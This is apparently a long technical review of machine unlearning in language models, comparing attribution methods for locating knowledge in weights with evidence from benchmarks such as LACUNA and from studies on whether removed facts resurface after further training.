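LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues released in July 2026, tests methods on knowledge planted in known weights. Its two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, contain personal data about invented people. The team divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own mask, a random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, with no overlap between masks. The masks select individual weights across the attention and feed-forward blocks, except in the last two layers. Training on text about a group updated only the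 weights in its mask, while training on ordinary text, mixed in throughout, updated all weights. Masks of 1 or 2 per cent were too small for the models to memorise the data.

Three groups are for removal and three are for keeping, so the target data entered through 15 per cent of the eligible weights. The team tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the model to make the target answers less likely. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to update. AlphaEdit rewrites feed-forward matrices in a few early and middle layers. A fourth method, OracleGrad, uses the true masks to change only the weights through which the target data entered. Its loss raises the error on facts to remove and lowers it on facts to keep.

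Localisation precision is the probability that a randomly chosen target weight shows more sign of editing than a randomly chosen weight outside the masks for removal, so chance is 0.5. The team scored the edits in several ways, such as by the size of the change or whether it reversed the planting, and reported each method's best result. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

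| Method | Target tokens still correct | Retained tokens still correct | Change in MMLU (points) | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63% | 59% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 37% | 98% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 18% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 2% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

OracleGrad has high precision because it could edit only the target weights. Its precision falls short of 1 probably because some of those weights barely moved. The other methods score near chance. The masks are random and don't follow neurons, rows or attention heads, so a method that edits whole neurons or matrices will hit target weights and others in proportion to their numbers. A precision of 0.5 shows that such a method did not single out the target weights, but it doesn't show that the method chose the wrong neurons, because these models have no right neurons to choose.

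OracleGrad's advantage was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model. SimNPO cut that model's MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data removed, while OracleGrad cut them by at most 1.5.

The resurfacing test checks whether removed knowledge returns after further training on other data. Boglioni's team trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other invented people, then prompted each model 200 times about each of 100 people whose data it should have forgotten. They counted a leak if the right answer appeared even once. For email addresses, MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large part of the data, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least.

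The advantage did not extend to every kind of data. For the numerical fields (phone numbers and driver's licences), SimNPO resisted the test as well as OracleGrad did, although its precision was only about 0.515. MemFlex, with a precision of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. A method can therefore pass this test without high precision. For driver's licences, SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked the same people's data, which suggests that some profiles are hard to forget whatever the method.

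The test is also mild because it reuses the team's instruction-tuning procedure, which trains only the last two layers. It can recover knowledge that still reaches those layers, but it can't undo edits in earlier ones. The larger model leaked much less than the smaller one, and Boglioni and colleagues could not tell whether it had lost more of the knowledge or the test was too weak to recover it.

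### Two results that seem to conflict

Lee's team found no benefit from editing the weights where the knowledge was planted, while Boglioni's team removed knowledge best by editing them, but their experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Value vector | Single weight |
| Region for the facts to remove | 10% of value vectors | 15% of eligible weights |
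| During planting | All other weights frozen | Ordinary text updates all weights |
| True region compared with | Random region, same size and loss | Other unlearning methods |
| Outcome | Forgetting against retention | The same, plus leaks after further training |

The results may disagree only because they measure different outcomes. If a random region can override the planted facts without altering them, it will do well on Lee's measures but could still fail a test of whether the facts resurface. Other evidence confirms that success on one kind of test does not guarantee success on the other. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained two models to imitate the outputs of an ideally unlearned model. One started from a model that had the unwanted capability, and the other started from random weights. Both came to behave like the ideal model, but the one that had started with the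 capability relearned it much faster.

LACUNA's choice of comparison is a bigger obstacle to accepting its result as evidence for localisation, because OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its loss and in how many weights it may change, as well as in where those weights are. Perhaps any 15 per cent of the weights would have done as well with the same loss. Lee's experiment controls for this but does not test whether the knowledge resurfaces.

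*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) added a random control to tests on LACUNA's larger model. It compared ten ways of choosing value vectors, including random choice, with equal numbers of editable weights, and scored each by the amount of forgetting minus the damage to other abilities. Random choice came ninth with one unlearning loss and last with another. On questions derived from TOFU, however, it beat activation size, MemFlex and WAGLE with both losses, as it had in Lee's study.

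LACUNA's masks select individual weights at random, and each value vector contains thousands of weights, so every vector has nearly the same proportion of target weights. Planting may have changed some vectors more than others, but no choice of whole vectors could isolate the masks. The better methods' advantage over random choice probably has more to do with how the chosen vectors respond to unlearning than with finding the planted data. The order of the methods also depended on the loss. When only the loss changed, one method fell from first place to eighth, and another rose from eighth to second.

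A separate experiment by Qian's team shows that where a fact is stored can matter little to the immediate result of unlearning it. The team planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices attached to the model. Their attribution score separated the two sites almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance. Yet unlearning through an adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, so the storage site was the better place to edit for only 17. The adapter was easier to train for unlearning wherever the fact had been stored. This agrees with Lee's result, but again the experiment did not test whether the facts resurfaced.

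One experiment could settle the question:

1. Plant the same facts in value vectors in one model and in scattered single weights in another, with ordinary text mixed into the training of both.
2. Unlearn the facts with one loss, updating the true region, a layer-matched random region of the same size, or a region chosen by an attribution method.
3. Blend the weights as Lee's team did, until all the versions forget and retain equally well.
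4. Train each version further on other data, once in the last layers only and once in all layers, and count how many facts return.

If the true region leaks less than the random one at step 4, finding the storage site helps erase the knowledge. If they leak equally, OracleGrad's success came from its loss or from the small number of weights it changed. The experiment should include a model that never saw the planted facts, because some leaks may be guesses. Email addresses are easier to guess than licence numbers, since they can often be predicted from the person's name, and a model gets 200 attempts at each. Boglioni's team also reported OracleGrad's clearest advantage on email addresses.

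The choice of data in step 4 matters too. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, point out that a weight's gradient is proportional to the activation of its input. If an input is active on the forgotten facts but inactive on the new training data, training won't change the weight, and an edit there will survive. They scored how much each edit was concentrated on weights that matter more for the facts to remove than for the facts to keep. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between this score and the amount of relearning was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. An edit may therefore last because later training doesn't change the edited weights, even if they never stored the fact.

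### Whether planted facts resemble ordinary ones

Even a clear result on planted facts would apply to an ordinary model only if planted knowledge is like the knowledge a model gains in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to a model that could change all its weights while learning its facts.

Planted facts may be too easy to find. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on children's stories. In one version, 100 of the stories appeared 128 times, and in the other, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. Integrated gradients found neurons whose removal erased the random strings. It was much less effective on the natural stories, and removing the neurons it picked out did more damage to the model's general ability. Ghosal's team argues that a model memorises natural text partly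 with the features it uses for language in general, and proves for a simplified network that training is biased toward this solution. A licence number is closer to a random string, but most facts a developer wants to remove appear in natural sentences.

Training on a single subject adds to the problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that these traces are stronger than those left by realistic training. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Chang's team trained each model on only one sentence, so their recall figures may be too optimistic. LACUNA mixes in 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, but the 3.4 billion tokens about invented people still make up 44 per cent of the total, a far larger share than a real person's details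 would make up in a model's training data.

Planted facts can behave much like ordinary ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts through 40,000 varied synthetic documents per fact. The model often used these facts in indirectly related tasks and defended them when challenged, and its internal representations of them, measured with probes, were much like those of true facts. The main exception was facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Facts inserted with AlphaEdit did poorly on all these tests. LACUNA's profiles appear in articles, social media posts and reviews, so its training is closer to the synthetic-document method than to AlphaEdit. But Slocum's team did not confine its facts to chosen weights, so the results support the realism of the planted facts, not of their location.

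The planted weights may be less separate from the rest of the model than the masks suggest. Ghosal's team also tried using repeated text to train only chosen neurons, and all other text to train the rest. Removing the chosen neurons still made the model worse on new text, increasingly so as training went on, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence. LACUNA's ordinary text updates every weight, including those in the masks, so other weights may come to depend on the planted ones there too. However, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that after labelled examples had directed a subject into chosen weights, unlabelled examples of that subject mostly updated the same weights. A planted region can therefore become where a model learns more about the subject.

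Knowledge planted in LACUNA's scattered masks may be harder for attribution methods to find than ordinary knowledge. If ordinary training tends to store related information in whole neurons, a method that scores neurons could find it but would fail on a random scatter of single weights. Boglioni and colleagues also accept that ordinary training may not store a memory in any small part of the model. In that case, no short list of units would be correct, and a method with perfect recall of planted neurons might still fail to find the knowledge a developer has to remove.

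## Removing a concept from an ordinarily trained model

In an ordinarily trained model, nobody knows which units encode a concept, so a developer has to judge a removal by its results. If the edit misses some of those units, the knowledge may return when someone rewords the question or trains the model a little further. Editing units that don't encode the concept makes the model's other abilities worse. Which failure is more likely depends on how the developer uses the attribution method's ranking of units.

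### Which units to edit, and how many

A developer with two conflicting lists can edit the units on one list, only the units on both, or every unit on at least one. These sets can differ greatly in size. For refusing hateful requests in Llama-3.1-8B, the LRP and integrated gradients lists share about 1,500 neuron rows and together contain about 26,100 distinct rows. The choice involves the same trade-off between missing relevant units and including irrelevant ones as shortening or lengthening a single list.

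No one seems to have directly compared the union and the intersection for removing a concept, so the choice has to rest on how much harm would come from wrongly including or omitting a unit, which depends on how the model is edited. Zeroing a wrongly included unit destroys whatever else the unit did. Retraining only allows the unit to change, and examples of what the model should keep can hold it close to its old value. The intersection or a short list is therefore better suited to zeroing, while the union can be acceptable for retraining. But wrongly included units still do harm in retraining. In Lee's experiments, updating the vectors that attribution methods chose did more damage, for the same amount of forgetting, than updating random ones.

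| Choice | Error it risks | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection, or a short list | Misses | The concept returns under rewording or further training |
| Union, or a long list | False inclusions | Unrelated abilities fall |
| Zeroing whole neurons | Loss of the other concepts each neuron carries | Other concepts fall along with the target |
| Zeroing only a range of activations | Misses outside the range, damage to other concepts inside it | Some of both |
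| Retraining only the chosen units | Misses, because frozen units keep what they hold | The answer returns in another question format |

### Zeroing whole neurons or a range of activations

Haider and colleagues tried to reduce the damage from zeroing neurons with several meanings. Their method, NeuronLens, records a neuron's activations on examples of the target concept and calculates their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It then zeroes the neuron only when its activation falls between $\mu-2.5\sigma$ and $\mu+2.5\sigma$. If the concept's activations follow a bell curve, that range covers nearly 99 per cent of them.

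The team compared this with zeroing the same neurons completely. They ranked the neurons of a model's second-to-last layer by average absolute activation and took the top half in GPT-2 and the top 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows how many percentage points of classification accuracy the models lost on the target concept and on the dataset's other concepts.

| Model and task | Target, whole neurons | Others, whole neurons | Target, range only | Others, range only |
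|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87 | 16 | 85 | 6 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 74 | 10 | 74 | 4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | 81 | 15 | 78 | 2 |
| Llama, news topics | 93 | 66 | 94 | 48 |
| Llama, emotions | 80 | 70 | 80 | 59 |
| Llama, encyclopedia categories | 99 | 91 | 99 | 66 |

The range limit kept nearly all of the effect on the target and always reduced the side effects. The remaining damage was small in GPT-2, but removing one news topic from Llama still lowered its performance on the others by 48 points, which is far too much for a targeted removal. GPT-2 was fine-tuned as a classifier for each task, whereas Llama worked from a few examples in its prompt. Removing a concept from a general language model is closer to the Llama case.

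This damage did not show up on general benchmarks. With the range limit, Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 7.0 to about 8, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed at about 53 per cent. A developer who checked only these figures would have concluded that the edit had almost no side effects. Testing the concepts closest to the target is much more informative.

Limiting the range also mattered more than the choice of replacement value. Replacing whole neurons with their averages raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8, which was worse than zeroing them, while scaling them down raised it by 2.9 to 3.7. With the range limit, every version raised it by about 1 or less.

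The same experiments show how much the choice of ranking can change the effect of an edit. On the emotions task, the team zeroed the top 30 per cent of Llama's neurons under three rankings, but none of them separated one emotion from the rest. With the Probeless ranking, the model's score fell by 75 points on the target emotion and 75 on the others. With the probe's ranking, it fell by 18 and 17 points. Ranking neurons by largest activation led to losses of 81 and 51, although the paper also gives a loss of 70 for the other emotions in what appears to be the same experiment.

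The number of neurons matters less with a range limit. In GPT-2, accuracy collapsed after zeroing more than about half of the layer's neurons completely, but declined smoothly after zeroing only activations within the range. A developer who isn't sure where to cut off a list can therefore use a longer one with less risk. However, the range limit is a rule that runs alongside the model and doesn't change its weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the rule and recover the concept.

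### Where tracing finds a fact and where an edit works

Permanent removal requires changing the weights, and researchers have often used attribution to decide which ones. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) introduced ROME, a method that replaces a fact by making a small change to one feed-forward matrix. The paper applies the change in an early-to-middle layer, where causal tracing had found the largest average effects, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

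In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that reasoning one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly.

1. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's tokens, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model lost the answer.
2. They restored the clean feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. This gave a tracing score for every layer.
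3. They used ROME to write a false answer into the model at each of nine layers, starting from the original model each time.
4. They compared the tracing score with the success of the edit at the same layer.

Their measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}.$$

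Tracing did not reliably show where to edit, since facts with a high tracing score at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing score and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8 per cent.

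A ceiling effect probably explains part of this. ROME's average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. That left little variation in success for tracing to predict, and much of the variation that the choice of layer explained may come from edits failing at the last layer. But the ceiling also supports the team's practical conclusion, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success can't confirm that tracing found the right place.

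Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the task, including erasing a fact. Tracing predicted success best in a variant they designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise added to the subject. Even in that variant, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, June 2026) examines agreement among attribution methods separately from their usefulness for editing. Masked diffusion models start from an answer made of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Park and Jo located facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, using causal tracing, activation times gradient, and zeroing the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers. They then moved an edit across the model, four layers at a time, and measured how often it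 succeeded.

| Rank correlation with causal tracing, across layers | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Zeroing feed-forward outputs | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of the edit | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The three attribution techniques agreed almost perfectly in both models, but they predicted the best layers to edit only in LLaDA. In Dream, edits kept working in later layers, where all three scores had already fallen. Despite this agreement, a developer could not have relied on the techniques to choose which layers to edit.

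The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because all three techniques measure effects on the output and scored windows of ten layers. Neighbouring windows share nine of those layers, which smooths the curves and makes them more alike. Methods can agree about a region of a model and still select very different neurons inside it, as LRP and integrated gradients did for refusal.

Park and Jo found that a well-placed edit can also fail because of how it was optimised. Edits to LLaDA succeeded for 92 per cent of facts whose new answer was a single token, but for only 27 per cent of those with four-token answers. The optimisation had covered only the starting state, in which the whole answer is blank, and not the partly filled states that follow. When Park and Jo included those states, success on four-token answers rose to 73 per cent, with the edit in the same layers.

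### Successful edits at random locations

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked how strongly a successful edit supports the claim that a concept is located where the edit was made. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Repeating an earlier experiment, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and pushed those heads' outputs towards the average for true answers. The edit made the model more truthful.

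At first, a random control seemed to confirm that these heads were special. Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of push to 16 sets of 16 random heads, and the heads chosen by the probes did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

But the same activations were used both to select the heads and to compute the push. A head with a weak probe also gives a noisy estimate of the direction to push in, so the edit was bound to work badly on that head. The shift in Antverg and Belinkov's experiment similarly favoured Probeless.

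Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They used an alignment method that makes true answers more likely relative to false ones, and let it change only the selected heads. Editing the 16 heads chosen by the probes this way worked about as well as training the output weights of all the attention heads, but editing the random sets often worked just as well.

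They then reduced the edit to one head. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 matched the result of training all of them, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe. If the same proportion held across the model, about 200 heads would each be enough alone. Each of those heads is sufficient for the change, in the sense used for sets of units, but that is no reason to think truthfulness is located in any of them.

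The experiment covers one behaviour in one older model, and it aimed to make the model more truthful, not to remove knowledge. The heads chosen by the probes also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have a special connection to truthfulness. Even so, if a developer edits the listed units and the model stops revealing the fact, that is weak evidence that the list was right, because an equally well-trained edit elsewhere might have done the same. A control that edits random units can hide this possibility if its edit is worse than the real one.

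### Training the layers that look up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that location does matter when the test goes beyond the original prompt. They tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on two sets of facts: which of three sports each of 1,567 athletes plays, and the general facts Hase's team had used.

Their approach relies on earlier research that divides fact recall into stages. When the model processes an athlete's name, feed-forward blocks in the early layers look up the sport and add it to the activation vector. Later components extract the sport from the vector and turn it into an answer. Guo's team found the lookup layers by training probes to predict the sport from the vector after each layer and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. For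 the general facts, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, they used path patching to find the feed-forward blocks that supply the extraction components.

Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the output, so they can select extraction components as well as lookup components. For one set of general facts, attribution patching selected components containing 60 per cent of the feed-forward weights involved in extraction but only 9 per cent of those involved in lookup. Causal tracing selected components containing 30 per cent of the extraction weights and 36 per cent of the lookup weights.

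The team then trained only the selected components to forget, with other losses to preserve the model's performance on the remaining facts and ordinary text. The lookup, tracing, patching and random sets contained equal numbers of weights. The table shows each model's accuracy after it was trained to forget which athletes play basketball. The second column gives accuracy on the kind of prompt used in training, and the third gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same athletes.

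| Weights trained | Basketball, same prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other sports | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

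The attribution patching result shows most clearly how a removal can fail. On the original prompt, the model appeared to have lost all the targeted facts, and it retained all the other sports facts. But when the questions about the targeted facts were multiple-choice, it still answered 77 per cent of them correctly.

The advantage of the lookup layers over no localisation was much smaller. Training the whole model, or all its feed-forward blocks, also brought multiple-choice accuracy down to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing among the four options. The random control is of little use as a comparison, because that model had not forgotten the facts even on the original prompt. The team had not tuned a learning rate for the random control and used the one for causal tracing.

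The benefit was clearer in a second task, in which the team edited models to give the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. The team then retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the places selected by causal tracing got up to 63 per cent right, compared with about 20 per cent for models edited in the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would give 33 per cent.

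However, models trained without localisation, or only in randomly chosen components, did about as well as the lookup edits on this relearning test. On the general facts, no version regained more than 7 per cent, so the test was too weak to distinguish them. The experiments therefore show that tracing the output can lead a developer to the wrong components, but they are weaker evidence that the developer needs to find the right ones.

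Guo and colleagues also used a probe to test whether the edited models still encoded the original sport. The probe could recover it almost perfectly from the early layers after edits guided by output tracing, but much less well after lookup edits. This fits the other results, though the comparison favours the lookup layers because probes were also used to select them.

### Changing an output and removing its source

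These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Hase's team, like Wang and Veitch, measured whether an edit changed what the model wrote. Guo's team also tested whether the change survived a new question format and further training.

A small model of recall shows why the answers can differ. Suppose the lookup layers write a number $s_a$ for the sport of athlete $a$, and two later routes read it:

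$$\text{completion}=r_1 s_a,\qquad \text{multiple choice}=r_2 s_a .$$

Setting $r_1$ to zero makes the model fail on every completion prompt, but the multiple-choice route still works. Edits at many places after $r_1$ could also override the completion, which is why edits at random heads or in nearly any layer can succeed. Setting $s_a$ to zero stops both routes and any others that use it.

The model also explains how relearning can bring back facts that were not in the new training data. All athletes share $r_1$, so if training on half of them restores it, the other half's sports become available again. If the edit instead erased $s_a$ for every athlete, training on one half provides no information about the other half's sports, and accuracy on those stays at chance.

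A developer can therefore change a model's output by intervening in many places, but only some of them allow a lasting change. This difference may explain why Lee's experiments and LACUNA seemed to disagree about planted facts. But real models may retrieve the same fact in several places, and the good results from training the whole model suggest that a developer can sometimes change the source of a fact without first finding it.

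This explanation reverses the usual preference for causal methods when a developer is choosing between rankings. Interventions on the output find units that the model uses, but these may be the ones that deliver the answer. In Guo's sports experiments, a probe did better at finding where to edit, even though a probe can't show that the model uses anything. It helped that the team looked for the point at which the information first appeared, rather than just taking the layers with the highest accuracy.

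### Maps that go out of date

Another problem is that retraining can move the mechanism that the attribution located. Chen, Chen and colleagues tracked this movement in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in *Navigating by Old Maps* (May 2026). Their units were the weight matrices of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. While training each model on a task, they repeatedly searched for the circuit behind that task and added up how much the importance of each connection had changed.

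The circuits changed even when the model had already answered every training example correctly. Connections in the attention blocks changed more than those in the feed-forward blocks. A developer who trains only components listed before training may therefore freeze some that the model would have come to rely on.

To measure the consequences, the team trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its science knowledge. They compared training all components, only the 800 that the initial map ranked as critical, and only 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and feed-forward components. Training either set of 800 worked better than training everything, but the critical set had no substantial advantage over the random one.

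Accuracy improved on both tasks when the team located the circuit after training instead of before. They trained the whole model, located the circuit in the result, then went back to the original model and trained only those components. This isn't a practical shortcut, since it requires a full training run to find out what to train, but it suggests that part of the problem was locating the circuit before training.

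The initial map did slightly better in unlearning. The team removed either biology knowledge or induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" after "Dursley" has appeared. The table shows the share of the target that the model got wrong after unlearning and its accuracy on the science questions it was still supposed to answer correctly.

| Components trained | Biology, target wrong | Biology, kept | Induction, target wrong | Induction, kept |
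|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Initial map | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Chen and colleagues argue that maps seem useful for removing knowledge because knowledge depends mainly on feed-forward blocks, which change less during training. The results point that way, but the map's benefit for biology was only about 2 percentage points on each measure. Their other evidence comes from arithmetic, where the map worked best with a list of 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80 per cent of the model. Even then, its accuracy was within a few hundredths of that from a random choice of components, and training that many is close to training the whole model.

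One remedy for outdated maps of concept neurons is to recompute them during training. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* does this for image generators with a method called TRuST, which scores neurons in the layers that connect the prompt to the image, updates only those with high scores, and scores them all again at the next step. The study found that the neurons an earlier method identified as encoding the concept changed after every training step, although that method used its initial set throughout.

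Compared with earlier methods, TRuST reduced the success rate of prompts designed to bring back the removed concept by a factor of up to 14, and needed up to 22 times fewer training steps. Both figures are best cases. Image quality hardly changed. TRuST also introduced new training objectives and a new attribution score, so these results don't show how much the repeated scoring contributed.

One comparison separates the effect of the score from the effect of recalculating it at every step. The older score used the error in the noise that the generator predicts while it forms an image, while TRuST's score uses the gradient of a measure of how well the finished image matches the prompt. Even with the older score recalculated at every step, unlearning took more than five times as many steps and eight times as long as with TRuST's score. Updating the map was not enough, because the two scores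 gave different maps.

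## Standards for an attribution used in removal

A probe's list of neurons may be good evidence that a person's home town can be read from them, without being evidence that deleting them will stop the model from naming the town. The evidence for a list of units therefore has to match what the developer claims about them.

### A test for each claim

| Claim about the units | Test | Control | Figure to report | Result that refutes it |
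|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Train a probe on them and score it on new examples | Random units, random labels, an untrained network | Accuracy above the best control | A control does as well |
| Used | Swap in values from a matched example without the concept | Random units in the same layers, moved equally far | Change in the output, beside the controls' change | No change, even with other high scorers altered too |
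| Necessary | Ablate the whole set | Layer-matched random sets | Share of the behaviour that remains | The behaviour survives |
| Sufficient | Alter only the set, or keep only the set | Layer-matched random sets with an equally well-trained edit | Share of the intended effect | The effect doesn't appear |

If random sets produce the same effect, the listed set may still be sufficient, but the developer has no reason to prefer it. Wang and Veitch found that random sets did produce the same effect for truthfulness.

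The least familiar control is an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper, a probe on the activations of a BERT model with random weights predicted better than chance whether film review sentences were positive or negative. This is probably because even a random network passes on some information about which words it received. A probe on a trained network has to beat that score before its accuracy is evidence of what the network learned.

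The number of random sets also matters. A test that only counts how many of the $B$ random sets the listed units beat cannot give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$. This minimum is 0.048 with twenty sets and 0.25 with the three that Eswar and colleagues used for each kind of request. Most of their differences were so large, however, that more sets would probably have confirmed them.

Necessity is harder to establish. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) calls a circuit necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour, so the test requires knowing what a model without the behaviour would score by chance. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts a model as right about verb agreement only if it ranks "is" higher after the singular subject and "are" higher after the plural one. A model that always ranks "is" higher therefore scores zero, whereas it would score half if each sentence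 were scored separately.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposed a stricter test. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, removing it should leave the model with scores that are statistically independent of the full model's scores on the same examples. Two hard-coded circuits passed, but only one of four circuits found in trained transformers did. Passing is still weak evidence, because the test assumes independence unless the data contradict it, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi's team also offers a version that compares the circuit with random ones, which puts the burden of proof on the person making the claim.

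### Before the edit

1. State the comparison examples, the kind of unit, the layers searched and the cut-off.
2. Report the overlap with a method from another family, next to the overlap expected by chance.
3. Rerun the method on new samples of examples.
4. Alter the listed units, and do the same to random and layer-matched sets.
5. Alter groups of units as well as single ones.
6. Try the method on planted knowledge of the same kind as the target.
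7. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the exact model that will be edited.

Low overlap at step 2 is a reason to test further, but it does not disqualify either list, since both may work. If several lists pass step 4, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

For step 5, the test used by Shilov and colleagues is a good example to follow because it checks whether the layers matter at all. The test also needs a comparison with random groups of the same size. Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged, while zeroing the six that handle "an" disrupted most of them.

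Step 7 is easy to skip. Eswar's team produced 70 edited versions of four models but reported layer-matched controls for only five, all made with LRP on Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who wants to edit Qwen3-8B can't assume that the same control would fail there.

Eswar's team also suggests predicting the cut-off from the share of rows with a strong contrast between harmful and benign prompts. With LRP on Llama-3.1-8B, that share was 5.8 per cent for hate and 1.9 per cent for legal requests, and the edits needed 2 per cent of rows for hate and 10 per cent for legal requests. With integrated gradients, the shares differed almost as much, but the edits needed only 0.5 and 1 per cent of rows. The share may therefore predict which category needs more rows edited without giving a usable cut-off.

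### After the edit

Tests of a removal should start with the model's outputs, using reworded questions, other formats such as multiple choice, and tasks that require abilities both close to the target and far from it. A probe should then test whether the information can still be decoded from the model, with a model not trained on it as the baseline.

The resurfacing test needs a baseline too. With 200 attempts per person, as in the test by Boglioni and colleagues, a model that guessed correctly 1 per cent of the time would appear to leak information about 87 per cent of the people if its guesses were independent. Only leakage above the rate for a model that never saw the data is evidence of remaining knowledge.

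Someone also has to read the recovered answers to check whether they look genuine. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge rose for five of six unlearning methods after the unlearned models were trained on school mathematics problems. For one method, general knowledge scores rose as well, so the model may simply have become more capable. Only 40 to 47 per cent of the recovered answers looked genuine, and the rest had contradictory reasoning or broken text.

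Finally, the developer should apply the same edit to random units, tune its learning rate separately, and compare the two edits at equal retention, as Lee and colleagues did.

### Traces in the weights

An edit can pass output tests by blocking access to knowledge without removing it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checks for this by inspecting the value vectors of feed-forward neurons. A value vector counts as a concept vector if the tokens it promotes clearly belong to a single concept. For Harry Potter, these tokens include "Harry", "Hog" and "Herm".

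The team built its test in four steps:

1. Discard 30 per cent of the value vectors in each layer, using their average score over the vocabulary.
2. Have GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector express one concept, and check the best by hand.
3. Add noise to each chosen vector, and keep it only if the model's answers change substantially for that concept and stay similar for others.
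4. After unlearning, compare the vector and its top tokens with the originals.

Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each have about 352,000 value vectors. The team kept 105 concept vectors in Llama and 180 in OLMo. The table shows results for Llama. BLEU measures how closely the model's answers match its answers before unlearning, with 1 meaning identical.

| Method | Overlap of top tokens, before and after | BLEU, target concept | BLEU, other concepts |
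|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| RMU (enhanced) | 0.722 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| MEMIT (maximum entropy) | 0.813 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

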